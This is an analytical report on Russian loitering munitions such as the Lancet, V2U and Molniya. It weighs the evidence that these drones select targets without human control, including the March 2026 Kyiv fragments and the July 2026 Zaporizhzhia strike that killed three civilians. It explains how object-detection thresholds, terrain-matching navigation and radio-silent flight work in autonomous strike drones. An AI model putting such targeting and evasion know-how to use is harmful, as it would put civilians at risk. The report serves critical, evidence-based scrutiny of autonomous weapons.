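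Defence Matters' *Ukraine intelligence exposes internals of Russian Lancet and Scalpel loitering munitions* lists target recognition, help in the final approach and more robust navigation among the functions the Jetson computer could support. The stored program would show whether the software can start an attack without a command, and a flight log would show whether it ever did so.

### Fragments in central Kyiv

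Early on 16 March 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its surroundings with more than 30 drones. Pieces of one fell near the Independence Monument on the Maidan, the city's central square. Mayor Vitaliy Klitschko said there was no fire and nobody was hurt, according to Kyiv Post. The fragments included the Lancet's X-shaped tail and rear propeller, and HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, later confirmed that the drone was a Lancet.

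A standard Lancet shouldn't have been able to reach Kyiv. Markic (2026) explains in *Ukraine, the case of the LANCET loitering munition over Kyiv* that it can fly for about 40 minutes and that its operator can control it out to roughly 50 km. At 110 km/h, it would cover 73 km in that time, but Kyiv is more than 200 km from Russian territory and about 90 km from Belarus.

According to Interfax-Ukraine, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express thought the drone had very probably used AI to navigate, find its target and fly in a swarm, all without a link to an operator. Its main evidence was a set of coloured circles like those on the V2U, which may help drones recognise one another in formation. It also didn't rule out that the drones had coordinated through the mobile network or mesh modems, which relay radio signals from drone to drone. But a modem may also give an operator a link to the drone,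 which would weaken the claim that it had none. And circles that help a drone follow its neighbours are not evidence that it can choose a target.

TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* presents a television comment by Oleksii Hetman, a retired Ukrainian major, as an explanation of the incident. Hetman said such drones carry a stored image of their target and search for it without any outside signal. He was explaining how the technology works and cited no evidence from the wreck.

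On 16 March Beskrestnov said that no Lancet could reach Kyiv and that Shaheds had probably dropped the debris on purpose, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *No Lancets can reach Kyiv* (2026). A day later he gave a different account, saying that Russia had launched 40 Lancets toward the city with extra batteries in place of their warheads, accompanied by Shaheds carrying Lancet fragments. He thought the manufacturer wanted a good story to win new orders, as ArmyInform's *Russian-style showmanship* (2026) reports.

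Conflict Intelligence Team doubted both versions. It argued that 40 drones, more than a third of the Lancets that LostArmour counts in a month, would be a lot to use on a stunt, and that the Russian public would hardly care which model had crashed in Kyiv. Bondar's figures weaken the first objection, since they make 40 drones only a tenth of a month's launches. Markic suggests that a Shahed or its cheap copy, the Gerbera, could instead have carried a Lancet most of the way and released it.

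Extra batteries explain the distance with the fewest new assumptions. The range Russian sources claimed for the Lancet was increasing at the time, and by early April www1.ru had a headline about a record flight of 200 km. HUR also said the drone was shot down over Kyiv, which makes dropped debris a less likely explanation. Later in 2026 Colonel Pavlenko, a Ukrainian officer, told Janes that Russia's weekly combined attacks, usually on the Kyiv region, included loitering munitions controlled through a mesh radio network. He did not name the Lancet, but his account makes a long flight with a working radio link more plausible. The number of drones and the purpose of the flight remain unknown.

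None of this is good evidence that the Lancet chose a target in Kyiv. A week after the fragments fell, HUR published its statement that an operator guides the Lancet in real time. It said only that the fragments "may indicate" an upgrade.

In his second account, Beskrestnov said that at such distances an operator can steer a Lancet by radio at an altitude of 1.5 km, but not down to the ground. If he is right, an operator could fly an armed Lancet over the city but would lose control of it on the way down, so the drone would need lock-on or target selection to finish the attack. From 1.5 km, even a vertical dive takes 18 seconds at 300 km/h and 49 seconds at 110 km/h.

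## Drones recovered without a link to an operator

HUR describes the Lancet as guided by an operator in real time. The V2Us that came down in Ukraine in the autumn of 2025 had nothing on board to receive commands, so no operator could have guided them. Earlier V2Us had a link to an operator, and so did at least one later V2U, so any claim about who controls this drone needs to specify a date.

### The V2U's link from 2024 to 2026

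HUR first noticed the V2U in photographs from 8 September 2024, five months before the drone's first known attack. According to Long War Journal, the photographs show cadets of the Kazan Higher Tank Command School with what appear to be V2Us at a public exhibition for Tanker Day, a military holiday.

In early May 2025 the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express described a drone that it could not yet name. It carried a camera, a Jetson computer, a laser rangefinder and 3G modems. Khomenko repeated the description in *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*, but despite that title, the modems could have allowed an operator to control the drone. By mid-May Beskrestnov was counting 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front. He assumed that the Russians were training the drone's software in combat, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is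 striking targets in Ukraine*.

HUR published its examination of the drone on 9 June. It had found a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator and noted that a person could fly the drone by live video through this link, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intel reveals inside look at Russia’s new V2U strike drone* (2025). In the same release, HUR presented autonomous target selection as the drone's special feature. On its sanctions portal, HUR more cautiously lists "automatic targeting possible", as quoted in SMG Conferences' *AI-Enabled Russian Loitering Munition Built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel Components*. The statements are compatible, since a drone can have both manual and automatic modes, but they don't show which mode the Russians used on any given flight.

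A reconnaissance version of the V2U appeared on all fronts in August. It lands by parachute after its mission, according to Hubina's *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025). In September Beskrestnov announced that at least three recovered V2Us had no modem and that the drone now had no communication channel, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. The press reports collected in the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) start on 23 September. Bondar found modems in V2Us intercepted in June and July but none in those intercepted in October and November. Given the September reports, the change came at least a few weeks earlier than her dates suggest.

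On 26 February 2026, Beskrestnov reported a V2U that had a link again, through a Chinese mesh modem, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems into V2U Strike Drones*.

### Why the missing modem outweighs the chip

The presence of a Jetson does not reliably show who controls a drone, because Russia uses it in very different ones. HUR's database of foreign parts included a Jetson from a ZALA 421-16E, a reconnaissance drone with no warhead, when Bondar analysed it in January 2026. The Lancet, which an operator guides, has also carried one. The V2U had a Jetson in June 2025, when a person could still fly it. Bondar writes that such components do not confirm autonomy.

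The presence or absence of a modem is better evidence than the drone's software, because nobody can steer a drone from a distance unless it has some kind of receiver. If a drone has no modem and no cable, no person steered it to its target, whatever program it was running. Someone with some knowledge of radios can check this by opening the drone, whereas finding out what a neural network would attack requires the stored program and somebody who can test it.

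The missing modem bears only on the last step in the decision chain, which is whether anyone can call off the attack. An ordinary Geran has no link either, and a person chose its target before launch. A V2U could in principle work the same way, by comparing its camera image with a stored picture of one building. The case that it selects its own targets therefore depends on the missing modem together with a camera, a capable computer and a neural network trained to find vehicles and people. A drone sent to a known building doesn't need such a network. In her summary, Bondar concludes from this combination that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. She later drops the "likely", but should have kept it.

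The drones probably flew without modems. A crash might throw a modem out, or a soldier who reached the wreck first might take it, but the same loss in three drones, and then in others over the next two months, would be a strange coincidence. In older V2Us the modem sat under a cover on top, and Beskrestnov published a photograph of the empty space. Bondar doesn't say how many drones were recovered in October and November, so it is unclear whether all V2Us flew without a modem that autumn or only some of them.

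HUR's June list also included an Intel adapter for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Ordinary Wi-Fi reaches a few hundred metres at best, so it might connect two drones flying side by side but not a drone and an operator 40 km away. Bondar says the later V2Us had no external communication system, which suggests that they no longer had the adapter either.

### How a detection network yields a target

According to Bondar, the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free object-detection network that the company Ultralytics released in 2020. YOLO stands for "you only look once", because the network finds and labels the objects in an image in a single pass.

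By default, YOLOv5 shrinks each frame to fit a square of 640 by 640 pixels and proposes 25,200 overlapping boxes. For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains any object and the probability that such an object belongs to each class the network has learned, then multiplies the two. If a box around a delivery van scores 0.8 for containing an object and 0.6 for "truck", its confidence score for "truck" is 0.48. The program then discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score.

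YOLOv5 detects objects, and traffic studies also use it to count cars. For a drone to attack what it detects, a programmer has to add rules that set which classes count as targets, how much confidence is enough, how many frames in a row the object must stay in view, which object comes first if there are several, and when to start the dive. A drone might attack a delivery van with a confidence threshold of 0.4 but fly past it with a threshold of 0.5.

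The person who sets that threshold decides how often the drone will hit the wrong thing and how often it will miss a real target. Nobody outside Russia has published the V2U's threshold, target list or target priorities. It is also unclear what the drone does if its battery runs out before it finds a target.

YOLOv5 is pre-trained to recognise 80 everyday classes, including "person", "car", "bus" and "truck" but not "tank". A developer would therefore have to retrain it to detect tanks, but would need little or no retraining for trucks. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* lists tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences as the V2U's targets, but gives no source. Calibre Defence found it unclear what the Russians had trained the drone to engage, but considered armoured vehicles and howitzers easy to recognise because they look distinctive. Both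 armies also use civilian vehicles near the front, and the drone would have to see uniformed soldiers getting into one to identify it as military.

The drone's software would have difficulty detecting distant people and cars. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view and the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, each pixel covers 90 cm at 500 metres, so a car is five pixels long and a standing person is two pixels tall. At 100 metres the car is 25 pixels long, which is enough to recognise it as a car but not to tell who owns it. A developer can improve detection by dividing the image into tiles and searching each one separately, but this is slower.

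Unlike most civilians, soldiers also try to hide. The Institute for the Study of War observed in 2025 that combat footage did not show the Lancet-3 attacking camouflaged targets, and the V2U probably has the same weakness. Calibre Defence says that Ukraine mostly keeps its armour away from the front line. A drone that searches for vehicles and attacks the clearest match may therefore find civilian cars more easily than tanks under netting, even if its developers did not intend it to attack civilians.

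Bondar writes that the network recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by "contrast, shape, and motion rather than semantic classification", which doesn't fit the rest of her description. YOLOv5 attaches a class to every box it keeps, and it examines one frame at a time, so it cannot detect motion. She describes the Molniya's tracker in similar terms. The most likely explanation is that the V2U uses YOLOv5 to find an object and a simpler tracker to follow it, and that she describes the two as one. She may also mean only that the network doesn't encode what a truck is used for.

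A planner can at least exclude buses if the drone's software sorts objects into classes, but nobody has chosen the type of target if the software only reacts to whatever stands out from the background.

### Flight without satellites, in groups

HUR found only one satellite navigation module in the V2U and took this as a sign that the drone probably navigates by its camera. Justin Bronk and Jack Watling of the British institute RUSI, quoted by Euromaidan Press, explain two navigation methods for which the V2U has equipment. The drone can match roads, rivers and forests in its camera image against a stored map. At low altitude the camera captures too little ground for this to work well, so the drone can instead measure its height above the ground with a laser. A series of these measurements forms a profile of hills and dips, which the drone looks for in its map. A Russian account, www1.ru's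 *The latest kamikaze drone with an American Nvidia Jetson Orin processor* (2025), adds inertial navigation with a magnetic sensor, which would guide the drone between good matches.

All this brings the drone to a location but doesn't select a target there, and some evidence cited for target selection is really evidence about navigation. Khomenko says that more than 100 GB of stored visual data might let the drone classify and select targets, but a map is the more likely reason for the large drive. A trained YOLOv5 network takes up a few hundred megabytes at most. An uncompressed colour map with half-metre pixels needs about 12 MB per square kilometre, so 100 GB would hold more than 8,000 square kilometres, a square about 90 km on each side. A drone with a range of 60 km could use a map of that size.

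Bondar reports that six or seven V2Us can fly in formation, at different heights so that they can see one another. If air defences shoot one down, the rest take evasive action and regroup. Several of the drones have coloured markings on their wings, and she infers, but can't confirm, that the onboard cameras use these to tell the drones apart. Long War Journal's simpler explanation, from June 2025, was that the drones communicated through their modems or Wi-Fi. That may have been true at the time, but it can't explain a formation of drones without radios.

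Some of the apparent teamwork may not require communication, since seven drones with the same program, map and route will do much the same thing when they reach the same village. The evasion after a loss is harder to explain this way and would be stronger evidence of a swarm, but Bondar does not describe an occasion on which it happened.

### The attack on Velykyi Burluk

Bondar's summary refers to civilian casualties from the V2U, but her chapter on the drone describes only one incident, in May 2025, without giving a location or casualty count. She writes that seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, formed a circle, and attacked.

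This is almost certainly the attack that Beskrestnov reported on 24 May in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. According to Long War Journal, he wrote that seven drones had apparently detected vehicles near a branch of the delivery company Nova Poshta and people at a nearby market. Calibre Defence calls it an "attempted strike". None of the three accounts gives casualty figures.

A different attack on the same market may have added to the confusion. *Russians hit Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv Oblast with drones* (Balachuk, 2025) reports, citing Ukraine's emergency service, that drones set fire to about 500 square metres of shops there on the evening of 22 July 2025 and that one person was injured. The service did not name the type of drone, so the injury is not evidence about the V2U. In September, Beskrestnov again mentioned that a drone had attacked a crowd in a market. Based on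 the resulting press reports, an automatic summary in the OECD database stated that the V2U had injured people.

Russia was launching dozens of V2Us a day, so they may well have killed or injured civilians. But the only public evidence Bondar offers of this is one attack without a casualty figure.

It is also uncertain whether software chose the target in Velykyi Burluk. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July still had modems, so the seven drones in May probably had them too, and somebody watching the video could have spotted the crowd and ordered the attack. The circling doesn't rule this out, because loitering munitions also circle while an operator looks for a target. An outsider would need to know the planned mission to tell that the drones had left it, perhaps from a memory chip in one that failed to explode. Bondar doesn't say whether anyone had such a chip.

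If the software did choose the target, Long War Journal suggests that the V2U may have been unable to tell military from civilian targets, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops use them. In the first case, the planner set a type of target that the software couldn't reliably recognise. In the second, the software worked as intended, and a person had decided to put every driver in the area at risk.

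### Forty minutes to an hour beyond recall

The electric V2U cruises at 60 km/h and can fly for up to an hour, according to HUR's figures in Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Without a modem, it cannot be recalled during the 40 minutes it takes to reach a target 40 km away, or for up to an hour if it circles until the battery runs down. Beskrestnov has also given a range of 80 km, which would take 80 minutes at that speed. Either the drone can fly faster or longer than HUR found, or the range is too high. He puts the petrol version's range at 100 km or more, which would take at least an hour and 40 minutes if it flies no faster than the electric one.

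A slow drone takes longer than a fast one to cover the same distance, so the period when it cannot be recalled is longer. For a Lancet, that period lasted no more than about a minute and a half after lock-on, and the operator had at least seen the target.

The mesh modem of February 2026 makes these figures harder to interpret. A mesh network lets an operator reach a distant drone by relaying signals through nearer ones. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* describes the network as a means of real-time control and lists the Gerbera, Shahed, Molniya and KUB among the other drones that use it. If all V2Us now carry this modem, the version that nobody could call back may have been in use only from September 2025 until some time that winter.

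But Beskrestnov found the modem in only one V2U, and the Russians may build the drone both with and without it. The lack of a modem is also better evidence that a drone had no operator than a modem is that it had one. A V2U with a modem still loses its link when it flies beyond the last relay, and the modem might carry only video or messages between drones. Russia also did not give up on drones without a link. In July 2026, Beskrestnov reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer. That combination had previously appeared only on the V2U, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

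The Russians might have wanted the link back to collect images. Beskrestnov thought they were using the V2U's flights to train its software, and Calibre Defence points out that this works only if they recover the drone or receive its data in some other way. A V2U without a radio that explodes on its target gives its makers no training data. The reconnaissance version could return its recordings by parachute, but they would not include any attacks.

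### Gerans and cruise missiles

Some Gerans gained a link to an operator during the period when the V2U was losing its own. In June 2025 Beskrestnov published photographs of the electronics of a Shahed-type drone with a camera, video guidance and an Nvidia Jetson computer. *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), HUR's entry for the drone on War & Sanctions, identifies the computer as a developer kit, which Nvidia sells to the public for experimentation. Militarnyi reports that the software compared objects in the video with stored models, either to steer the final approach or to select a target automatically. Steering the final approach is lock-on, but automatic target selection would make the drone an autonomous weapon, so the report does not establish whether it was one.

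On 16 September 2025, Ukrainians recovered an undamaged Geran-3, a jet-powered version of the Geran drone, from a cornfield. It had a camera, a live video feed and a mesh modem that allowed an operator to control it in real time, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine recovers Russia’s undamaged Geran-3 jet kamikaze drone*.

A camera and a modem can give humans more control over a Geran than they had before. Nobody can recall the ordinary version, which flies at about 180 km/h and takes three hours and twenty minutes to cover 600 km. With the added equipment, an operator can watch the final approach and turn the drone away if a bus has stopped in front of the target. The operator can also use the link to hunt for trains and trucks that a Geran could not hit before, which is presumably why Russia added it.

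ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports, citing HUR, that Russia has also begun to fit the Geran-2 with a passive radar seeker to find and strike air defences. The seeker needs no neural network. It detects radar signals and steers toward their source, and a radar is much harder to confuse with a civilian vehicle. If the crew sends the drone to the position of one known radar, the seeker only guides the last part of the flight. If the crew sends it to an area to strike any radar there, the planner sets the kind of target and the seeker picks the particular one, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radars in this way since the 1990s.

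HUR found parts of the same seeker in the S-71, the air-launched cruise missile in which it also identified a Jetson. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, reports that HUR published data on 35 electronic components. The list contains no finding about the missile's software.

According to an investigation that AIN published with the Molfar Intelligence Institute in November 2026, the Kh-101 cruise missile navigates with an optical guidance system called Otblesk-U, which compares the ground with stored images. Newer weapons do the same with a small module called Susanin, built around a cheap single-board computer of the Raspberry Pi type. AIN says the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya use the module, whose hardware is also powerful enough for target lock-on.

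| Weapon | Equipment | Link to an operator | What the equipment suggests about target selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kh-101 | Otblesk-U | None reported | Navigation only |
| Geran-4, Geran-5 | Susanin module | None reported | Navigation, possibly lock-on |
| Geran-3 of September 2025 | Camera, mesh modem | Live video | Operator can choose |
| Geran-2 of June 2025 | Camera, Jetson | Video guidance | Operator or software |
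| Geran-2 with radar seeker | Passive radar seeker | None reported | Seeker may choose among radars |
| S-71 | Jetson, radar seeker parts | None reported | Unclear |

AIN also reports on the people behind the technology. In 2023 Aleksei Florov, co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros, told the defence ministry that he was talking to AI entrepreneur Stanislav Ashmanov's team about a guidance system for small piloted drones. Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, spoke in 2022 about drone cameras, real-time image processing and navigation without GPS. His name later appeared on patents for automatically recognising military equipment, finding objects from images and guiding aircraft.

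Of those subjects, only the recognition of military equipment comes close to target selection, and reconnaissance drones need it as much as attack drones do. An inventor can also patent something that no factory builds. The patents and Florov's talks are therefore evidence that Russian developers wanted these functions, but they don't connect a particular program to a particular wreck. AIN writes that Ukrainian intelligence has reported drones and cruise missiles able to find and choose their own targets. That matches what HUR published about the V2U, but it goes further than HUR's statement about the S-71, which was that the Jetson "may indicate" artificial intelligence.

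AIN's account also gives a reason not to treat every video link as proof of human control. It cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement. If software on a Geran marks a building and the operator has seconds to confirm it, the operator may do so without assessing the target. Investigators could not tell from the modem in the wreckage how carefully the operator had looked.

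## The attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a wall in the city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three people. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was watching through its camera or could have turned it away. The attack is the best-documented case of a Russian drone killing people without an operator, although much of the evidence comes from other drones of the same type.

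### The ordinary Molniya

Most Molniyas have an operator. Bondar describes three versions. The Molniya-1 carries several kilograms over 30 to 40 km. The Molniya-2 has a second engine and a range of up to 80 km. The Molniya-2R is a reconnaissance drone with a more powerful computer and a satellite link, reportedly through Starlink. The original drone cost about $300, and better optics and a satellite link raise the price to about $5,000.

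Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, more than 70 a day. Even at $5,000 each, they would have cost $11 million, a little over half the cost of the roughly 400 Lancets launched that month.

All the mass-produced versions can lock on to a target that the operator has marked. In an assessment published in April 2026, Bondar saw this as a practical answer to jamming rather than a bid for full autonomy. Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia the following month.

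In July, Russia launched some Molniyas without a control link, but it was also extending the link on others. According to Lenta.ru, Beskrestnov reported that month that Russia had begun using Gerbera drones to control Molniyas, presumably by relaying radio signals. The outlet also reported that a Molniya flew 120 km, skirting jammed areas, and destroyed its target.

### Beskrestnov's warnings

On 1 July, Beskrestnov wrote that a Molniya with no control antennas had attacked a Ukrainian site. It carried only a camera and a computer, an arrangement he had seen on the V2U. The Ukrainian website InternetUA quotes him as saying that navigation, the search for targets and the attack "will become fully autonomous". He called the find a bad sign and asked Ukrainians to report similar wreckage to him or to their commanders.

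Beskrestnov had good evidence that nobody had steered this drone by radio. He predicted that such drones would find their own targets, but he did not say that this one had done so. It may have been flying to a building that a person had picked.

Two days later he wrote that Russia was using the autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reproduces his photograph of one such drone but gives no count. His reports went from one drone to mass use in two days, but he may have been late to report use that had already begun, since Ukrainian officials later dated the tests in Zaporizhzhia to May.

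He also warned that drone detectors no longer helped. These receivers sound an alarm when they pick up a drone's radio signals, so a drone that transmits nothing doesn't set them off. A drone without a link therefore gives people in the city less warning, and it has no operator who might spare them.

### Reports from the day and the later reconstruction

Russian drones had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since the morning of 6 July, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, which first reported three people hurt in one of the strikes. KP.UA wrote that Russia had hit a petrol station "again", and reported one dead and ten hurt. Later in the day Glavnoe reported two dead and nine hurt. Both counts total 11, so the second person killed was probably among those first listed as wounded.

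The final death toll was three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

These first reports did not distinguish the strike from other drone attacks on the city. That changed on 24 August, when The New York Times published Kramer's article, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. In this account, about six drones flew together towards a petrol station without transmitting radio signals. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

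The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, described the strike differently on the day, saying that a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station. Glavnoe reported damage to cars parked there. Fedorov may have been imprecise, as officials often are in the first hours, or both descriptions may be true and more than one drone got through. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the most detailed summary of the investigation, reports that some of the drones exploded while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. If one drone exploded on the forecourt and another against the wall, somebody had to work out which explosion killed whom, and the published accounts don't explain how.

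### The evidence for autonomy

The investigators found no antenna for an operator's signals on the drones they examined, and air-defence officials detected no transmissions from the group in flight. The two findings support each other, and the second covers the drone that exploded as well as those inspected on the ground. An operator needs live video to steer a drone into a target, and a drone can't send video by radio without transmitting.

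In a city, the lack of a detected signal would be weaker evidence on its own, because the early V2Us used a modem on the mobile phone network, and a drone with such a modem would be hard to pick out among thousands of phones. But a modem also needs an antenna, so the wrecks make it unlikely that these drones used one.

Another reason Meduza gives is that the drones came in one large wave after another. A large attack is easier to mount without an operator for every drone, but this reason adds little because Russia also launches ordinary Gerans in large numbers.

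An Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Molniya is stronger evidence of object-detection software than one in a Lancet. The Orin adds only about 1% to the price of a Lancet, but it may cost as much as the whole original Molniya, and cheaper hardware is enough for lock-on. Because the Molniya's main selling point is its low price, its manufacturer probably had another reason to add the chip, and object detection is the obvious candidate. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Bondar told The New York Times the Nvidia chips were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. That claim is careful, since Russia could experiment with AI without letting it choose targets.

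The investigators also found terrain images on the computer. According to Meduza, these had been loaded into the module, and the drone could compare them with its camera view to stay on course. Tom's Hardware also describes imagery loaded for navigation. If these accounts are right, the images are evidence of navigation, not of target selection. A report by the Norwegian news agency NTB, carried by Tu.no, instead describes images and mapping that the drone had made on the way, but NTB probably got this detail wrong, since the other two accounts agree. Recordings from the flight would be far more valuable, because they might show what the software detected and when it started its final approach.

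The code is the strongest part of the case. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted and that its code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Nobody can read the targets from a trained neural network itself, which is mostly a very long list of numbers. But developers usually store the names of the object classes alongside it, and a program that steers a drone at certain classes has to specify which ones. The investigators presumably read these parts.

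The accounts give propane tanks as an example of such a class. The standard version of YOLOv5, the network that the V2U reportedly uses, has no class for propane tanks. It is unclear whether the Molniya uses the same network, but somebody probably had to collect pictures of propane tanks, label them and train the software on them. If the officials' reading is right, a person decided in advance that this drone should look for propane tanks.

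Russia left the program unencrypted on a drone that Ukraine was likely to recover. The most likely reason is haste, since Ukrainian officials describe the flights as tests.

### What the investigators did not show

Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. According to Tu.no, the data came from drones that had not exploded.

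The argument about the fatal drone therefore rests partly on its resemblance to the drones recovered from the attack. It flew in a group that was silent on the radio, and the recovered drones had a Jetson and readable code but no antenna, so it probably had the same equipment. This inference is reasonable, because six drones flying together to one petrol station are likely to come from the same batch. But if Russia was testing the software, it might have sent drones with different versions, or some with it and some without, to compare how they performed.

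The accounts also omit the code, the full list of target classes and any log of the flight. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but this identifies only the part, not what the program does. Outsiders still depend on Ukrainian officials for information about the program. These officials want the world to worry about Russian weapons, and their own forces are testing similar drones. They could remove much of the doubt by letting an independent laboratory copy one of the memory chips.

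### Who chose what

According to The Insider, operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station, and the software picked a target by itself only in the last stretch of the flight. Applied to the decision chain, the investigators' account gives these answers:

| Question | Answer for 6 July | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the area? | Planner | Terrain images, officials' account |
| Who set the kind of target? | Planner chose a petrol station, developers added propane tanks | Officials' account, code |
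| Who picked the particular target? | Planner picked the station, software was to pick the object in it | Officials' account, code |
| Who picked the moment of attack? | Planner, roughly, by timing the launch; software was to start the final approach | Officials' account |
| Who could call it off? | Nobody, after launch | No antenna, no transmissions |

The attacks on other petrol stations that morning support the view that people chose this kind of target. So does a strike three days later, when Russian forces hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three, according to the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, which doesn't identify the type of drone. Several drones are very unlikely to have hit petrol stations in one week by chance.

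Nobody could recall the drone at any point in its flight. None of the accounts gives the launch site or the drone's speed. 24 Kanal gives the Molniya's range as 30 to 60 km, which would take 18 to 36 minutes to fly at an assumed 100 km/h.

The drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon if its target is described as a propane tank, because software was meant to select the tank without further action by a person. If the target is described as the petrol station, a person selected it before launch, and the drone resembles a Geran that flies to fixed coordinates, with software that only improves its aim. A Russian official could use the second description without disputing any of the investigators' findings.

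It is unclear what the drone does if it reaches the station and finds no propane tanks. Knowing this would largely settle whether the weapon is autonomous. If it dives on the station anyway, the software only chooses the point of impact, much as upgraded Lancets reportedly aim for the weak points of a vehicle. If it flies on until it detects tanks somewhere else, the software chooses which place to attack, and it would be hard to deny that the weapon is autonomous. The answer should be in the code that the investigators have read.

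Even on the first reading, the software had little effect on who was in danger. A petrol station is small, and an exploding propane tank could kill people anywhere on it. The planner had already accepted that risk by sending explosives to a petrol station in a city. The choice between a tank and a pump some metres away mostly affected the size of the fire.

### How others described the attack

Several accounts claimed more than the evidence supports. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to fuller accounts, people selected the station, and the drone that killed the three never reached it. Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion piece for The Moscow Times, that the drone "determined targets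 on its own", but does not mention in that passage that people had chosen where to send it.

By Ukraine's account, people decided to strike and left the details to the machine. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defence of Zaporizhzhia, nevertheless told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike", and compared the future to a *Terminator* film.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three were the first people Russia had killed "without a human in the loop". This claim makes sense only if "the loop" means the choice of the final target, because no person controls an ordinary Geran during its flight, and Gerans have been killing people since 2022.

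Bondar made the narrower claim that nobody had previously documented a Russian drone killing civilians while its targeting was fully autonomous. In April she had written of civilian casualties from the V2U, which is also supposed to select its own targets. The two statements are compatible if those casualties were injuries or were never properly documented.

### The wall

Even Bondar's careful wording does not fully fit the crash. The software's reported target was a propane tank. The people who died were sheltering beside a building, and no person or program is known to have chosen them as targets.

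The software may not have selected a target before the crash. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says the drone was aiming for the propane tanks. But if the apartment building stood between the drone and the petrol station, it probably hid the tanks from the drone's camera, and the drone may still have been using its stored images to find the station. In that case, the target-selection software played no role in the deaths. A person sent the drone to the station, and it hit the building on the way, as a badly aimed rocket might have.

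Alternatively, the drone may have detected the tanks over the roof or past a corner, turned towards them and struck the building as it descended. A simple tracker doesn't check whether the wings will clear an obstacle. In that case, the software's choice of target would have put the drone on the path that killed three people, though the software wouldn't have selected them as targets. The available accounts don't show which explanation is correct, and probably only a log from the fatal drone could, if one survived the explosion.

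The absence of an operator matters in both cases. An operator with live video might have seen the building in time to climb, or noticed the people and turned away. The operator might also have crashed, because piloted drones hit walls too and buildings often block the signal close to the ground. But a decision someone made before launch left this drone with no operator who could intervene.

### Russian reactions and later reports

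The summaries of the investigation by Meduza, The Insider and Tu.no contain no comment from the Russian government, although all three discuss Nvidia's role and two include its reply. If Moscow did respond, it could have said that an official had chosen a target and was responsible for the choice, as its UN papers require, but this would also have meant admitting an attack on a petrol station.

On 1 July, five days before the attack, Life.ru, which states that it receives financial support from Russia's digital ministry, ran Beskrestnov's warning about the drone under a headline that begins "Without communication or control from outside". The article presents the drone as an achievement of Russian industry, which it credits with making drones more effective and less vulnerable to Ukrainian jamming. The headline's word for control, *контроль*, is the same one Russian diplomats use for the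 human control they promise to preserve. Life.ru doesn't speak for the foreign ministry, and the article quotes no Russian official, but this state-supported outlet evidently saw no harm in boasting that the drone operated without outside control.

On 4 September, eleven days after the New York Times article, Lenta.ru published two items on Molniyas with AI. In one, the Russian military expert Alexei Leonkov said that all drones at the front were starting to use AI. He described this as a response to jammers that cut the signal between the drone and "the operator who controls it". He said the system helps a Molniya by reporting which targets are present, but he didn't say who then picks one. Neither item mentions the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

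The other item reports an interview with Beskrestnov, whom Lenta.ru by then described as an adviser to Ukraine's president. He said that Russia was actively using smart Molniyas loaded with the parameters of the targets it wanted, *определённых зданий и техники*, which can mean either "specific buildings and equipment" or "certain kinds of buildings and equipment". Under the first reading, a person picks each target before launch and the drone only has to recognise it, while under the second, software chooses the individual targets. He also said that such a drone needs no satellite navigation because it navigates visually, which fits either reading.

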